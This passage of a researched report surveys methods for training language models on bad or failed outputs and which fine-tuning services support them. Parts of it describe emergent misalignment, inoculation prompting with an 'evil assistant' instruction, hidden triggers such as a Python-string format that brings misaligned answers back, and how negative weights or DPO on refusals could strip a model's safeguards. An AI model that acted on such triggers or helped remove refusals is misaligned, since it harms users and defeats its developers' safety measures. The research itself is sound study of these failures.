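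With ordinary fine-tuning, each doubling of the training data raised accuracy by less than one percentage point on average. Likra's accuracy instead jumped somewhere between 64 and 256 wrong training answers. The steepest rise, from 64 to 128, took only eight more updates. Training on right answers was almost unnecessary, since Likra did nearly as well when the untouched Mistral-7B replaced the model trained on them. The results also held for other models and tasks. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct went from 55% with ordinary fine-tuning to 73% with Likra on the science questions, and Mistral-7B went from 85% to 96% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a passage.

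Hamdan and Yuret then varied the wrong answers. Plausible wrong options for the same question helped most, as expected from the calculation above. Answers to other science questions helped less. Even unrelated text, such as "is playing the piano" in reply to the question about compounds, brought accuracy to 70%, above the 66% from ordinary fine-tuning.

The information argument can't explain that last result. One possible reason for it is that some answers are common phrases, to which a model assigns a high probability whatever the question. A model trained on mismatched answers would do the same, so dividing by that model's probabilities would remove the bias.

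A few hundred wrong answers can't have taught the model much science. Hamdan and Yuret conclude that it already had the knowledge but also gave a lot of probability to plausible errors. In line with this, after training only on wrong answers, the model gave less probability to the right answers to new questions than it had before.

Likra is only indirect evidence for negative fine-tuning, because it never lowers the probability of a wrong answer in the model that would write the text. The wrong options in a test may also share a recognisable style, which would make them easier to spot than a chatbot's own mistakes.

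### Failures as ordinary targets

A developer who wants a model to write better answers, not just choose between them, can train it on failures labelled as failures. In *NAT*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2025) tested this on agents, which are models that work through a task by calling tools such as a calculator or a search engine. (This is not the group that studied the direction of negative updates.) GPT-3.5 attempted each training task up to three times, and the researchers checked its final answers against the correct ones.

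More attempts produced few new successes. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, the number of solved questions rose from 1,620 to 1,950 after the second round and to 2,120 after the third. Many questions therefore had only failed attempts and no good answer to pair with them.

Wang, Han and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on both successful and failed attempts to answer questions, using the ordinary loss. In their method, negative-aware training, each successful attempt follows a request for a solution that "correctly" answers the question, and each failed attempt follows a request for one that "incorrectly" answers it. When they tested the model, they always requested a correct solution. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

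| Training | Four maths tests, average | HotpotQA | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes only | 51.0 | 27.8 | 55.4 |
| DPO | 49.6 | 26.4 | – |
| PPO | 51.1 | 28.2 | 60.0 |
| Successes and failures, no labels | 54.9 | 28.8 | 62.4 |
| Successes and failures, labelled | 55.9 | 29.6 | 65.8 |

More than half of the gain on each task came from adding the failures without any label, which suggests that they helped because they were partly right. Results with failures of different quality also support this explanation. In another comparison with 2,000 successes, adding 10,000 failures by GPT-3.5 raised the maths average from 55.9% to 64.6%, but adding 10,000 by a fine-tuned Llama-2-7B lowered it to 52.7%. A developer whose bad examples come from the model in training is closer to the second case.

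Labelling the failures did not fully stop the model from learning their mistakes. It made faulty tool calls 3.6% of the time after training on successes alone, 10.5% after training on unlabelled failures as well, and 7.9% when the failures were labelled. Accuracy still rose because the reasoning improved. On HotpotQA, Wang, Han and colleagues improved results further by labelling nearly right failures differently from badly wrong ones.

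*Learning from Mistakes* trained a model on wrong solutions alone, without labels. It fine-tuned one copy of Qwen2.5-7B on wrong solutions to maths problems and another on the same number of right ones, all written by Qwen3-8B. Both copies scored 53.5% on maths tests, but on three tests of general reasoning, the copy trained on wrong solutions averaged 66.2% and the copy trained on right ones averaged 51.4%.

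Many of these solutions may have been correct but marked wrong. Gemini-2.5-Pro sorted the errors into categories and put 71% of the maths failures under "Evaluation System", a name that suggests a problem with the marking, and only 5% under logical errors. When the training questions came from MMLU, a general knowledge test, logical errors made up nearly half of the failures, and the benefit outside the training subject was much smaller. Qwen2.5-7B scored 3.6 points higher on maths after training on wrong solutions than on right ones, and the two larger Qwen models gained nothing. The study therefore confirms that developers discard useful text when they drop every failed attempt, but it does not show that models learn well from the errors themselves.

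A developer can try to extract what a failed attempt got right. *Exploring Expert Failures Improves LLM Agent Tuning* (2025) criticises negative-aware training and a DPO-based method for treating every action in a failed attempt as bad. Its own method continues the task from selected points in the failed attempt to find out which actions were helpful, and trains the model on those.

Labels work less well when the content is plausible. *Believe It or Not* (2025) describes training models on invented documents that opened with a disclaimer saying they were false. The disclaimer weakened the models' belief in outlandish claims but had little or no effect on their belief in more plausible ones, even though the models could easily identify the documents as false when asked. This fits the earlier experiment in which models trained on insecure code surrounded by warnings still wrote insecure code.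 Labels may therefore fail on near-misses, which are the mistakes a model can learn the most from.

### Control tags in pretraining

A control tag is a special token that marks text as good or bad, and a developer can place one before every sentence. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, compared tags with several alternatives by training 124-million-parameter models from scratch on 3.3 billion tokens. They had three separate aims: to avoid offensive text, to avoid personal details such as email addresses, and to write Python code that follows a standard style guide.

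A program scored each segment, meaning a sentence or line of code. Tagging put a "good" or "bad" tag before each segment based on its score, and the finished model wrote text after a "good" tag. Filtering dropped documents with poor average scores. A third method trained normally on good segments and applied the unlikelihood loss to bad ones.

Tags reduced the average toxicity score from 0.0141 with ordinary training to 0.0011. No other method beat them on both bad output and general ability for any of the three aims. Filtering reduced bad output nearly as much as tags did, and more for code style, but it lowered general ability more than any other method on code and personal details. Unlikelihood training greatly reduced toxicity but only slightly reduced the other two faults. The model trained with it to avoid toxicity was very poor at predicting the last word of a passage, and the one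 trained on code solved the fewest programming problems.

A model that followed its tags perfectly would write much the same text after a "good" tag as a model trained only on good text. The advantage of tags over filtering must therefore come mostly from the useful things that bad text also teaches, such as grammar, facts and working code.

The drawback of tagging is that the model also learns to produce the bad text. Korbak and colleagues had another language model write prompts designed to provoke bad output and refine them over ten rounds. Tagged models resisted these prompts much better than ordinary ones, but every model's output kept getting worse, with no sign of levelling off. Unlikelihood training gave by far the strongest resistance on toxicity and the weakest on personal details. Pushing bad text down can therefore make a model more resistant than tagging does, but not reliably,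 and it weakens other abilities.

Tags were also less effective when they were added late. On personal details, the bad-output score was 0.0013 with tags throughout pretraining and 0.0018 with tags only in the second half. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less data than half of pretraining, so a developer who starts from a finished model should expect a smaller benefit. The models were tiny by current standards, but Korbak and colleagues point to Google's PaLM 2, whose developers later reported good results on toxicity after tagging only a fraction of the pretraining data.

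### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

Labels and tags require someone to separate good examples from bad ones, but sometimes every example has both a wanted and an unwanted trait. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) adds an instruction to the training data to show the unwanted trait, then leaves that instruction out when the model is in use.

In one test, all the training answers were in Spanish and in capital letters. After GPT-4.1 trained on them with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", it answered new questions in English but still often used capitals.

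This can work because supervised fine-tuning pushes a token's probability up with a strength equal to one minus that probability. If the instruction raises the probability of a Spanish word from 0.01 to 0.99, the push falls from 0.99 to 0.01, so training does little to change the model's choice of language. The capitals are still unexpected, so the model learns them. A separate paper with the same title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), supports this account. It found that prompts that drew out the bad behaviour more strongly before training were better at suppressing it afterwards.

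Tan and colleagues also applied the method to emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, begins to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Training with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" almost completely prevented this, but the models still learned the narrow fault and showed it when the instruction was removed.

Later work has shown that the suppressed behaviour often survives. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that harmless prompts similar in form to the inoculation instruction could bring it back, as could prompts with the opposite meaning. On-policy training data weakened this effect but did not remove it.

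Good data can hide bad behaviour in the same way. When GPT-4o was trained on 20% insecure code and 80% helpful conversation, it gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time. The rate rose to 22.3% when the instructions asked for the answer as a Python string, a format that resembled the insecure code. Training on 10,000 good conversations after the insecure code did not remove the problem either. A control tag is also a cue that separates good behaviour from bad, so tagged models may have similar hidden triggers, though Dubiński and colleagues did not test tagged models.

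### Subtracting what the model learned

A developer can also train on bad outputs without a label and then reverse the change. If w₀ stands for the original weights and w₁ for the weights after ordinary fine-tuning on the bad outputs, the new weights are

w₀ − λ(w₁ − w₀),

where λ sets the strength.

For a single training step, this is the same as gradient ascent with its step size multiplied by λ. Over many steps the two methods give different results because ordinary fine-tuning, unlike gradient ascent, slows down by itself. As a result, w₁ − w₀ soon grows very slowly. The developer can also try several values of λ without retraining.

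Weight subtraction affects other outputs much as gradient ascent does, but more mildly, so it is better understood as a limited negative update than as a way to avoid one. Suppose the logits in the four-token example are the weights, and training takes two steps on "Perth". With λ at 1, subtracting the change raises the probability of "Sydney" from 0.70 to 0.85 and lowers that of the correct answer, "Canberra", from 0.20 to 0.11. Two steps of gradient ascent would take them to 0.89 and 0.08.

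Inoculation adapters use weights trained on bad data without subtracting them. In *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), Riché, Tan and colleagues train a small set of added weights, called an adapter, on the unwanted trait alone. They then freeze this adapter and keep it attached to the model while they train a second one on data with both wanted and unwanted traits. After training, they discard the frozen adapter. Like an inoculation prompt, the frozen adapter already produces the bad behaviour during training, so there is less pressure on the second adapter to learn it.

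Inoculation adapters also work for traits that no prompt can draw out. In one test, the training answers were in French, written in a cipher that the model could not use on request. An inoculation prompt failed to stop it from learning the cipher. With an inoculation adapter, the model learned to speak French without reliably learning the cipher, even though it never saw an unencoded French word in training.

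Riché and colleagues compared the adapters with four other methods, but not with weight subtraction. Across nine tests, the adapters had the best average trade-offs between keeping wanted traits and suppressing unwanted ones, and the simplest version left fewer hidden triggers than prompts did. The results were too uncertain to say how much better the adapters were.

### Rewriting the bad answer

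Rewriting works only if a person or model can supply a better answer. In *Training LLM-Based Agents with Synthetic Self-Reflected Trajectories and Partial Masking* (2025), a stronger model checks each step an agent takes. When a step is wrong, it adds a reflection and a correction, and the corrected run becomes training data. If the loss leaves out the faulty step, as with the weight of 0 described at the start, the agent can learn to recover from the mistake without learning to make it.

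More recent methods keep less of the original attempt. In *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026), a teacher model reads the failed attempt and writes new examples for related tasks. The teacher is instructed to teach the general procedure and forbidden to copy the answer.

Another option is to relabel a failed attempt with a goal it did achieve, then train on it as a success. If an agent was asked for the cheapest red bicycle and found the cheapest blue one, its attempt becomes an example of how to find a blue bicycle. *AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) uses language models to identify these goals and relabel the attempts. Human raters judged about 97% of the new labels correct on WebArena, a set of tasks on websites. Processing 3,000 attempts cost $2.98 and took about 26 minutes, so expense is no longer a strong reason to discard such failures. However, the method teaches an agent to do other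 things well and does not directly correct what it did wrong.

When developers can't change an agent's weights, they can train a separate model to warn it. *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* (2026) compares failed and successful attempts at the same task to find where they diverge and turns these points into training examples. If an agent always fails a task, the method gives it guidance based on the correct answer so that there is a successful attempt to compare.

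The wording of such a warning can matter. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) gave small models a record of a tool call that had just failed. Among a fixed set of options, the probability of repeating the failed call rose from 0.06 to 0.54. Describing the failure without quoting the call removed 76% of the effect. The experiment used prompts, not training, and the largest model had only 1.7 billion parameters.

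### Secrets in negative examples

Rewriting also keeps sensitive text out of the training targets, whereas labels and tags train the model to produce that text after a cue. Negative updates are meant to make the text less likely, but Roger (2023), in *Large Language Models Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text*, found that models sometimes generate text they were only trained to avoid.

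Roger used Pythia-160M, a model with 160 million parameters, and passwords of 16 tokens drawn from a set of 26. Training had three phases:

1. The model learned to produce random passwords after the word "regular".
2. DPO trained the model to prefer random passwords to 2,560 particular ones, again after "regular". The particular passwords became extremely unlikely, and the model had to memorise them to tell them apart from the others. Roger froze the second half of the network in this phase.
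3. The model learned to produce 95% of the particular passwords after the word "reverse", while DPO continued to push all of them down after "regular".

The model was never trained to produce the remaining 5% of the particular passwords. Even so, after "reverse", the model at its peak gave their tokens an average probability of about 4.3% over eight runs, which is 13% higher than chance (1 in 26, or 3.8%). The model had learned to use knowledge that it could only have gained from negative updates.

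A 13% increase per token makes a whole 16-token password about seven times as likely. But the chance of guessing one at random is about 1 in 4 × 10²², so the model would still almost never write one out in full. Choosing the peak slightly favours a positive result, but this bias probably doesn't explain the effect, because random passwords, which never repeated in training, stayed just below chance on the same measure.

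The experiment shows that a model can use text it has only been trained against, but not how often this happens in practice. Roger repeated each password 60 times and explicitly taught the model to reverse its negative training on most of them. The effect disappeared without the two prefixes or the frozen layers, and it appeared in only some of the Pythia models. Larger models memorise text more easily, which might strengthen the effect, but a test on a 160-million-parameter model can't show whether it does. Roger also points out a more direct risk. Anyone who can see a model's logits could look for tokens with abnormally low scores and work out what the developer trained against.

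The result is still a good reason to remove passwords and descriptions of unpatched security flaws from negative examples, which costs little.

### Where a substitute is enough

The substitutes usually make training on bad answers alone unnecessary when the goal is to make a model better at a task. A corrected answer gives the model something to imitate, and rewriting has become easy wherever a stronger model or a program can check the result. A stronger model's failed attempts are often worth training on without correction. When the goal is only to choose among several answers, Likra uses the bad ones directly.

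Plausible mistakes are harder to deal with. Hamdan and Yuret found that training on right answers barely reduced the probability of plausible wrong answers to new questions, and rewriting mistakes only produces more right answers to train on. A developer can pair the mistake with its correction in a preference loss, but this reintroduces negative updates, although not as a separate training stage. If nobody can supply a correction, KTO can use the bad answer without one, but it also makes negative updates and needs good answers to other prompts.

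None of the substitutes is adequate when an output must be rare in every context, as with instructions for making a weapon. A model trained with labels, tags or inoculation can still produce the behaviour when given a certain cue, which an attacker might find. Training on rewritten answers teaches the model a better response but may leave it able to give the old one. Filtering the pretraining data avoids the problem only if the developer knows what to remove before training begins. The remaining option for a finished model is unlearning, which uses direct negative updates but also often suppresses the knowledge without removing it.

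## What services, libraries and published recipes use

Most commercial fine-tuning services accept a bad answer only when it is paired with a better one. Fireworks AI used to accept bad answers alone, with negative weights, but it has closed that service. Several newer services let developers write their own loss function, which allows nearly every negative update described so far.

### OpenAI

OpenAI's supervised fine-tuning accepts only 0 and 1 as message weights, so a developer can exclude a bad reply from training but cannot train against it. In *Fine tuning using negative examples*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer described teaching GPT-3.5 Turbo to write sentences around coded words, but the model kept producing invalid codes. The developer proposed adding conversations in which the assistant used a wrong code and the user pointed it out, but worried that the model would learn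 to make the mistake and wait for the correction. The worry was justified, because supervised fine-tuning makes the wrong reply more likely unless its weight is 0. Other participants recommended good examples instead, and the developer concluded that the original plan was impossible for the time being.

Another developer set the weight of deliberate mistakes to 0 and reported in *Unable to get "weight" field to work* that the model seemed to learn them anyway. One user's report isn't enough to tell whether the service or the data was at fault.

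OpenAI also offers DPO, on pairs that differ only in the assistant's last message. OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Techniques* (2025) demonstrates it for an invented company that wants its support assistant to sound enthusiastic. GPT-4.1 mini writes two replies to each of 500 questions, a preferred one as an "outrageously friendly" agent and a rejected one as a terse agent with no empathy. When a customer asks where a gadget is, the rejected reply is "Provide your order number for delivery status." The negative examples are generated for the demonstration, and many are correct answers in the wrong tone. A developer who only had replies that users complained about would still have to write or generate a better reply to pair with each one.

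OpenAI lets customers set β between 0 and 2. This setting controls how long DPO keeps raising the chosen answer's probability relative to the rejected one's. According to OpenAI's guide, a high β makes updates smaller and so preserves the model's earlier behaviour. By the formula given earlier, in which each update has a weight of β × sigmoid(β(b − a)), this is true only after the first steps. With β at 2, the weight starts at 1 and falls to 0.0001 once the chosen answer has gained 5 units of log-probability on the rejected one. With β at 0.1, it starts at 0.05 and is still 0.04 at the same point. The guide recommends starting with a β of about 1, though its sample code uses 0.1.

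OpenAI recommends supervised fine-tuning before DPO because, it says, this makes the later updates smaller and more stable. Ren and Sutherland found that a longer supervised stage worsens squeezing, but this doesn't contradict OpenAI's claim, which is about the quality of the finished model. OpenAI's guide gives no measurements of that quality.

A third option, reinforcement fine-tuning, needs no stored answers, good or bad. According to OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, the service samples several answers to each prompt and scores them with a grader the customer supplies. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. To stop a model from repeating a false claim, a developer could write a grader that gives 0 to any answer containing the claim and 1 to any other. OpenAI warns that the method is useless when a model always gets the lowest score or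 always gets the highest, so it can't correct a mistake too rare to appear in the samples.

### The end of fine-tuning at OpenAI

OpenAI is closing all three options. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page gives the dates:

- From 7 May 2026, organisations that had never run a fine-tuning job could not start one.
- From 2 July 2026, the same applied to organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days.
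- From 6 January 2027, the remaining customers will not be able to start new jobs either.

Customers can keep using a fine-tuned model until OpenAI shuts down the model it was based on. OpenAI has scheduled the shutdown of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, including their fine-tuned versions, for 14 January 2027, so one fine-tuned on the last permitted day would run for about a week.

Reinforcement fine-tuning ended sooner. It worked only with o4-mini, and OpenAI scheduled both o4-mini and its fine-tuned versions for shutdown on 23 October 2026. OpenAI suggests GPT-5.6 Terra as the replacement but does not offer reinforcement fine-tuning for it. The method therefore had no documented base model after that date, although OpenAI doesn't state this outright.

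In the forum thread *Reinforcement Fine Tuning using gpt-4.1-mini*, a researcher asked for an alternative to o4-mini. A reply advised building a supervised training set for GPT-4.1 because that model would last longest, and the researcher agreed to explore this. The reason for moving from reinforcement fine-tuning, which uses negative updates, to a method without them was unrelated to how well either works.

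### Microsoft, Amazon and Together AI

The other large providers offer much the same options. In April 2026, Microsoft extended reinforcement fine-tuning of o4-mini to more than 13 regions of its cloud and let customers use GPT-4.1 models as graders (Microsoft, 2026). Its service also accepts preference data for training. Microsoft sets its own retirement dates, so OpenAI's closure does not by itself end these options.

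According to AWS, Amazon's cloud division, SageMaker supports supervised fine-tuning, DPO and several kinds of reinforcement learning, but it limits PPO to Amazon's own Nova models. AWS recommends DPO on Nova for improvements based on user feedback and error analysis. This is close to what a developer with a log of complaints wants, but each rejected response must still be paired with a preferred one. On Bedrock, another Amazon service, customers can run reinforcement fine-tuning on open-weight models with at least 100 prompts and a grader.

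Together AI, which rents out open models, gives the most direct advice about bad answers. It advises developers who want to reduce a particular failure to pair it with the desired behaviour and run DPO. For developers with only one answer per prompt, it recommends supervised fine-tuning, so its advice offers no way to use a bad answer without a good one to pair it with.

Together AI also reports the log-probabilities of the preferred and non-preferred answers separately during a DPO run. This lets a developer notice likelihood displacement, in which the preferred answers lose probability too. The accuracy figure it also reports doesn't show this, because it measures only how often the preferred answer has become more likely relative to the non-preferred one.

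### Negative weights at Fireworks AI

In June 2026, Fireworks AI's managed service let customers train directly against a bad answer. According to its *Supervised Fine Tuning* guide, each example could have a positive, negative or zero weight, which the software multiplied by the example's loss. The company's *Weighted Training* explained that a negative weight "reverses the learning signal". A customer could have uploaded a file of bad answers, each with a weight of −1, and run plain gradient ascent without writing any code.

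The guides gave no example of a negative weight and no advice on how large it should be. Their examples gave more weight to good answers and less to noisy ones. A customer who wanted to use a negative weight would have had to guess its size, and a bad guess could have done a lot of damage to the model.

By November 2026 the option was gone. Fireworks AI no longer accepts new jobs for managed supervised fine-tuning or DPO. Its revised guide, which now serves customers with existing jobs, describes a data format with no weight for the example as a whole. Individual messages can still have a weight, but 0 leaves the message out and any other number includes it. Under these rules, a developer who gave a bad reply a weight of −1 would be training the model to produce it.

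Databricks has also retired its managed fine-tuning service, according to the service's *Tutorial*. Both companies now direct customers to services where customers run their own training code, which takes more skill but gives them far more control over the loss.

### Tinker and custom losses

Tinker, a service from the AI company Thinking Machines, is the clearest example of this newer kind. The developer writes the training loop in Python, and Thinking Machines runs the model on its own computers. Thinking Machines' *Cross-Entropy* page defines the supervised loss on each token as

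−weight × log p,

where p is the token's probability. The page describes the weight as either 0 or 1. But one of its examples trains a small model on a large model's probabilities and uses those probabilities as weights, so the software accepts at least fractions.

Negative weights enter through a different route. Thinking Machines' *Custom Loss Functions* explains how Tinker turns any loss based on log-probabilities into a weighted cross-entropy. Write l(i) for the log-probability of token i and L for the developer's loss. By the chain rule,

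gradient of L = sum of (dL/dl(i)) × (gradient of l(i)).

The gradient of weighted cross-entropy is the sum of −weight(i) × (gradient of l(i)), so the two are equal if

weight(i) = −dL/dl(i).

Any loss that rises with a token's probability has a positive derivative for that token, so it gives the token a negative weight. The next table lists the weights for losses from earlier sections, assuming one-token answers and a model that has not yet begun this training. The model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.70 and "Perth" 0.01.

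| Loss on a bad token | Formula for the weight | "Sydney" | "Perth" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Left out of training | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient ascent | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Unlikelihood | −p/(1 − p) | −2.33 | −0.01 |
| NPO, β = 1 | −2p/(p + p_ref) | −1 | −1 |
| DPO, rejected answer, β = 0.1 | −0.1 × sigmoid(0.1(b − a)) | −0.05 | −0.05 |

These losses differ only in the weights they apply to the log-probabilities. The logit of the bad token moves by the weight times 1 − p, so with unlikelihood the logit of "Sydney" falls by 2.33 × 0.30, or 0.70, as derived earlier.

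The weights are correct only for the current version of the model, so Tinker has to recalculate them at every step. Its servers first run the model forwards and send the log-probabilities to the developer's computer, where the developer's function computes the loss and its derivatives. The servers then do an ordinary training pass with the resulting weights. With the extra forward pass, a step needs 1.5 times as much computation as it would with a built-in loss, and it can take up to three times as long.

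The loss function stays on the developer's computer, and the service receives only numbers. A service that accepts the negative weights DPO needs would therefore have difficulty blocking gradient ascent.

### Unlikelihood in a few lines

The function below combines supervised fine-tuning with the unlikelihood loss, in the form that Tinker requires. `labels` holds 1 for each target token to imitate, −1 for each to penalise and 0 for each to ignore.

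```python
import torch

def make_loss(labels, alpha=0.1):
    def loss_fn(data, logprobs):
        loss = 0.0
        for lp, y in zip(logprobs, labels):
            good = lp[y > 0]
            p_bad = lp[y < 0].exp().clamp(max=0.999999)
            loss = loss - good.sum() - alpha * torch.log1p(-p_bad).sum()
        return loss, {"loss": loss.item()}
    return loss_fn

client.forward_backward_custom(data, make_loss(labels)).result()
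```

`exp()` turns log-probabilities into probabilities, and `log1p(-p_bad)` computes log(1 − p). The `clamp` keeps the logarithm from becoming infinite when a probability rounds to one, but it also switches off the penalty above 0.999999. The last line only computes the gradient, and a separate call to `optim_step` changes the model's weights.

Labelling each token separately lets a developer penalize only the wrong words in a bad answer. In "The capital of Australia is Sydney", the developer would label "Sydney" −1 and the other tokens 0. This works only if someone can identify the wrong word.

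Baseten's similar service, Loops, passes ignored positions to the function with a log-probability of 0, which means a probability of 1. If the function didn't exclude them, it would treat each one as a mistake the model was certain to make.

### Other routes to a negative update

Tinker can also compute log-probabilities for several candidate tokens at each position, which the CRINGE loss requires. That loss depends on the difference between the logits of the bad token and one alternative, which equals the difference between their log-probabilities because the softmax normalizer cancels.

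Targeted Negative Training doesn't need negative weights. A developer could take the most likely tokens from a frozen copy of the model, drop "Sydney", rescale the probabilities of the rest, and use them as ordinary supervised weights. With a real vocabulary this is an approximation, because tokens outside the candidate list get a weight of zero. Even so, a service limited to positive weights can lower the probability of a chosen token if it accepts several targets per position.

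The built-in reinforcement learning losses are a third way to train a model away from undesired outputs. According to Thinking Machines' *Loss Functions*, they take an advantage for each token and the log-probability the token had when the model sampled it. The developer's code calculates the advantages, so they don't have to add up to zero and could all be negative, as in Zhu and colleagues' training on wrong answers only.

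This also works on stored bad answers if the developer first runs the untrained model over them, saves the log-probabilities and supplies these in place of the sampled ones, with every advantage set to −1. In the version that Baseten describes, the loss on a token is the negative of the advantage times the ratio of its new probability to its old one. The equivalent supervised weight is then −p/p_ref, where p_ref is the token's starting probability. The weight starts at −1, as in gradient ascent, and shrinks to −0.1 once the token is ten times less likely. NPO with β at 1 has a weight of −0.18 at that point, though it applies the ratio to the whole answer. This lets developers use a loss meant for something else to train on bad answers alone, but like NPO, it does nothing to protect the model's other outputs.

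Clipping can limit the push further. Fireworks AI's *Loss Functions* describes three methods built into the Training API, its programmable service. Its version of GRPO limits rises and falls equally, clipping the ratio at 0.8 and 1.2. The DAPO variant uses 0.8 and 1.28, so a good token's probability can rise by 28% before clipping stops the push, while a bad token's can fall by only 20%.

Fireworks AI's Training API uses the same custom-loss call as Tinker, at the same extra cost, and Fireworks provides instructions for moving code from Tinker. In March 2026, its ready-made recipes covered supervised fine-tuning, DPO, ORPO and reinforcement learning. None was for unpaired bad answers, so a developer had to write that loss.

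The table compares what customers could do with each service at the date of its documentation.

| Service | Supervised weights | Preference loss | Reinforcement learning | Custom loss | Unpaired bad answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, November 2026 (existing customers only) | 0 or 1 per message | DPO | None after 23 October 2026 | No | No |
| Fireworks AI, managed, June 2026 (supervised and DPO since closed) | Any number per example | DPO | Yes | No | Yes, with a negative weight |
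| Fireworks AI, Training API, November 2026 | 0 or 1 | DPO, ORPO | Yes | Yes | With a custom loss |
| Thinking Machines, Tinker, November 2026 | 0 or 1, fractions in one example | DPO as a custom loss | Yes, with signed advantages | Yes | With a custom loss or negative advantages |
| Baseten, Loops, December 2026 | 0 or more per token | DPO (in beta) | Yes, with signed advantages | Yes | With a custom loss or negative advantages |

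### Open-source libraries

Developers who train on their own machines can change the loss however they like, so the relevant fact about a library is which losses it provides ready-made. Nearly all libraries include DPO and related losses. Google's Tunix lists DPO and ORPO in its *Supervised fine-tuning (SFT)* reference, and Meta's fairseq2 lists those two along with CPO and SimPO in its *Preference Optimization* guide. All four losses train on pairs of preferred and rejected responses.

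KTO is the usual choice when answers don't come in preferred and rejected pairs. Ludwig, an open-source training framework, recommends it when thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are easier to collect than comparisons. Hugging Face's widely used TRL library has a KTO trainer, and so do Axolotl, LLaMA-Factory and Unsloth, three popular tools for fine-tuning open models.

KTO can also save memory, which matters to hobbyists. Many developers train only an adapter and leave the original model unchanged. According to Backpropagate's *Preference tuning (ORPO / SimPO / KTO)* guide, TRL gets the reference model's probabilities by switching the adapter off, so no second copy of the model has to fit in memory. Backpropagate, a small project for training on a single consumer graphics card, offers KTO partly for this reason.

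KTO is meant to be used with good examples as well as bad ones, so a KTO trainer is not a tool for training on bad answers alone. The tools built for forget sets are unlearning toolkits, which researchers use mainly to compare methods.

### Three published recipes

Ai2, a non-profit research institute, released Olmo 3 in November 2025 along with its training data and code. Ai2 trained the reasoning model with supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. For DPO, it took most of the preferred answers from a large Qwen3 model and the rejected ones from a much smaller Qwen3 model. The rejected answers were therefore off-policy, and Ai2 chose them because they were reliably worse.

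Hugging Face built the DPO-style pairs for SmolLM3, released in July 2025, in much the same way. The model received extra training on reasoning text, supervised fine-tuning and preference training with a variant of DPO. Hugging Face then merged the result with an earlier version to recover its ability to handle long documents.

DeepSeek trained R1, released in January 2025, by alternating between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning with GRPO, a wrong answer received a negative update if the model sometimes got that question right. When DeepSeek later sampled answers to build a supervised dataset, it kept only the correct ones.

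All three of these recipes use negative updates, but only in stages that also make good answers more likely. Three recipes are a small sample, and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish theirs in comparable detail, so a stage that trains only on bad answers could exist without outsiders knowing.

### Stated reasons and likely ones

Providers seldom explain why they leave out negative weights. The clearest documented reason is compatibility with OpenAI's data format, which led Fireworks AI to limit message weights to 0 and 1 even while it allowed negative weights on whole examples. Fireworks AI also described message weights as a filter for choosing which replies to train on, a use that doesn't require negative values. Thinking Machines describes the weights in its supervised loss in a similar way.

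One participant in the OpenAI forum thread *Fine tuning using negative examples* offered another reason, that language models are inherently bad at negative prompts. But a prompt that tells a model what to avoid doesn't change its weights, so this is weak evidence about negative training. Nobody in the thread supported their advice with an experiment.

The risk of ruining models is a plausible explanation, although no provider has given it as a reason. Gradient ascent can quickly make a model produce gibberish, and a company that trains models from uploaded files would have to deal with customers who had paid for a broken one. Technical difficulty is a less likely explanation, since Fireworks AI only had to multiply each loss by a number.

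Services may also worry about misuse, since a customer could upload a model's refusals with negative weights to make it comply with dangerous requests. However, DPO allows nearly the same thing, with refusals as the non-preferred answers, and OpenAI offered it anyway. OpenAI guards against misuse by testing each fine-tuned model in 13 categories of harmful or sensitive content and blocking models that fail too often.

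Screening training data could also hinder negative fine-tuning. OpenAI automatically checks reinforcement fine-tuning files before training on them. A similar check on negative examples might reject the answers a developer most wants to train against, such as instructions for making a weapon.
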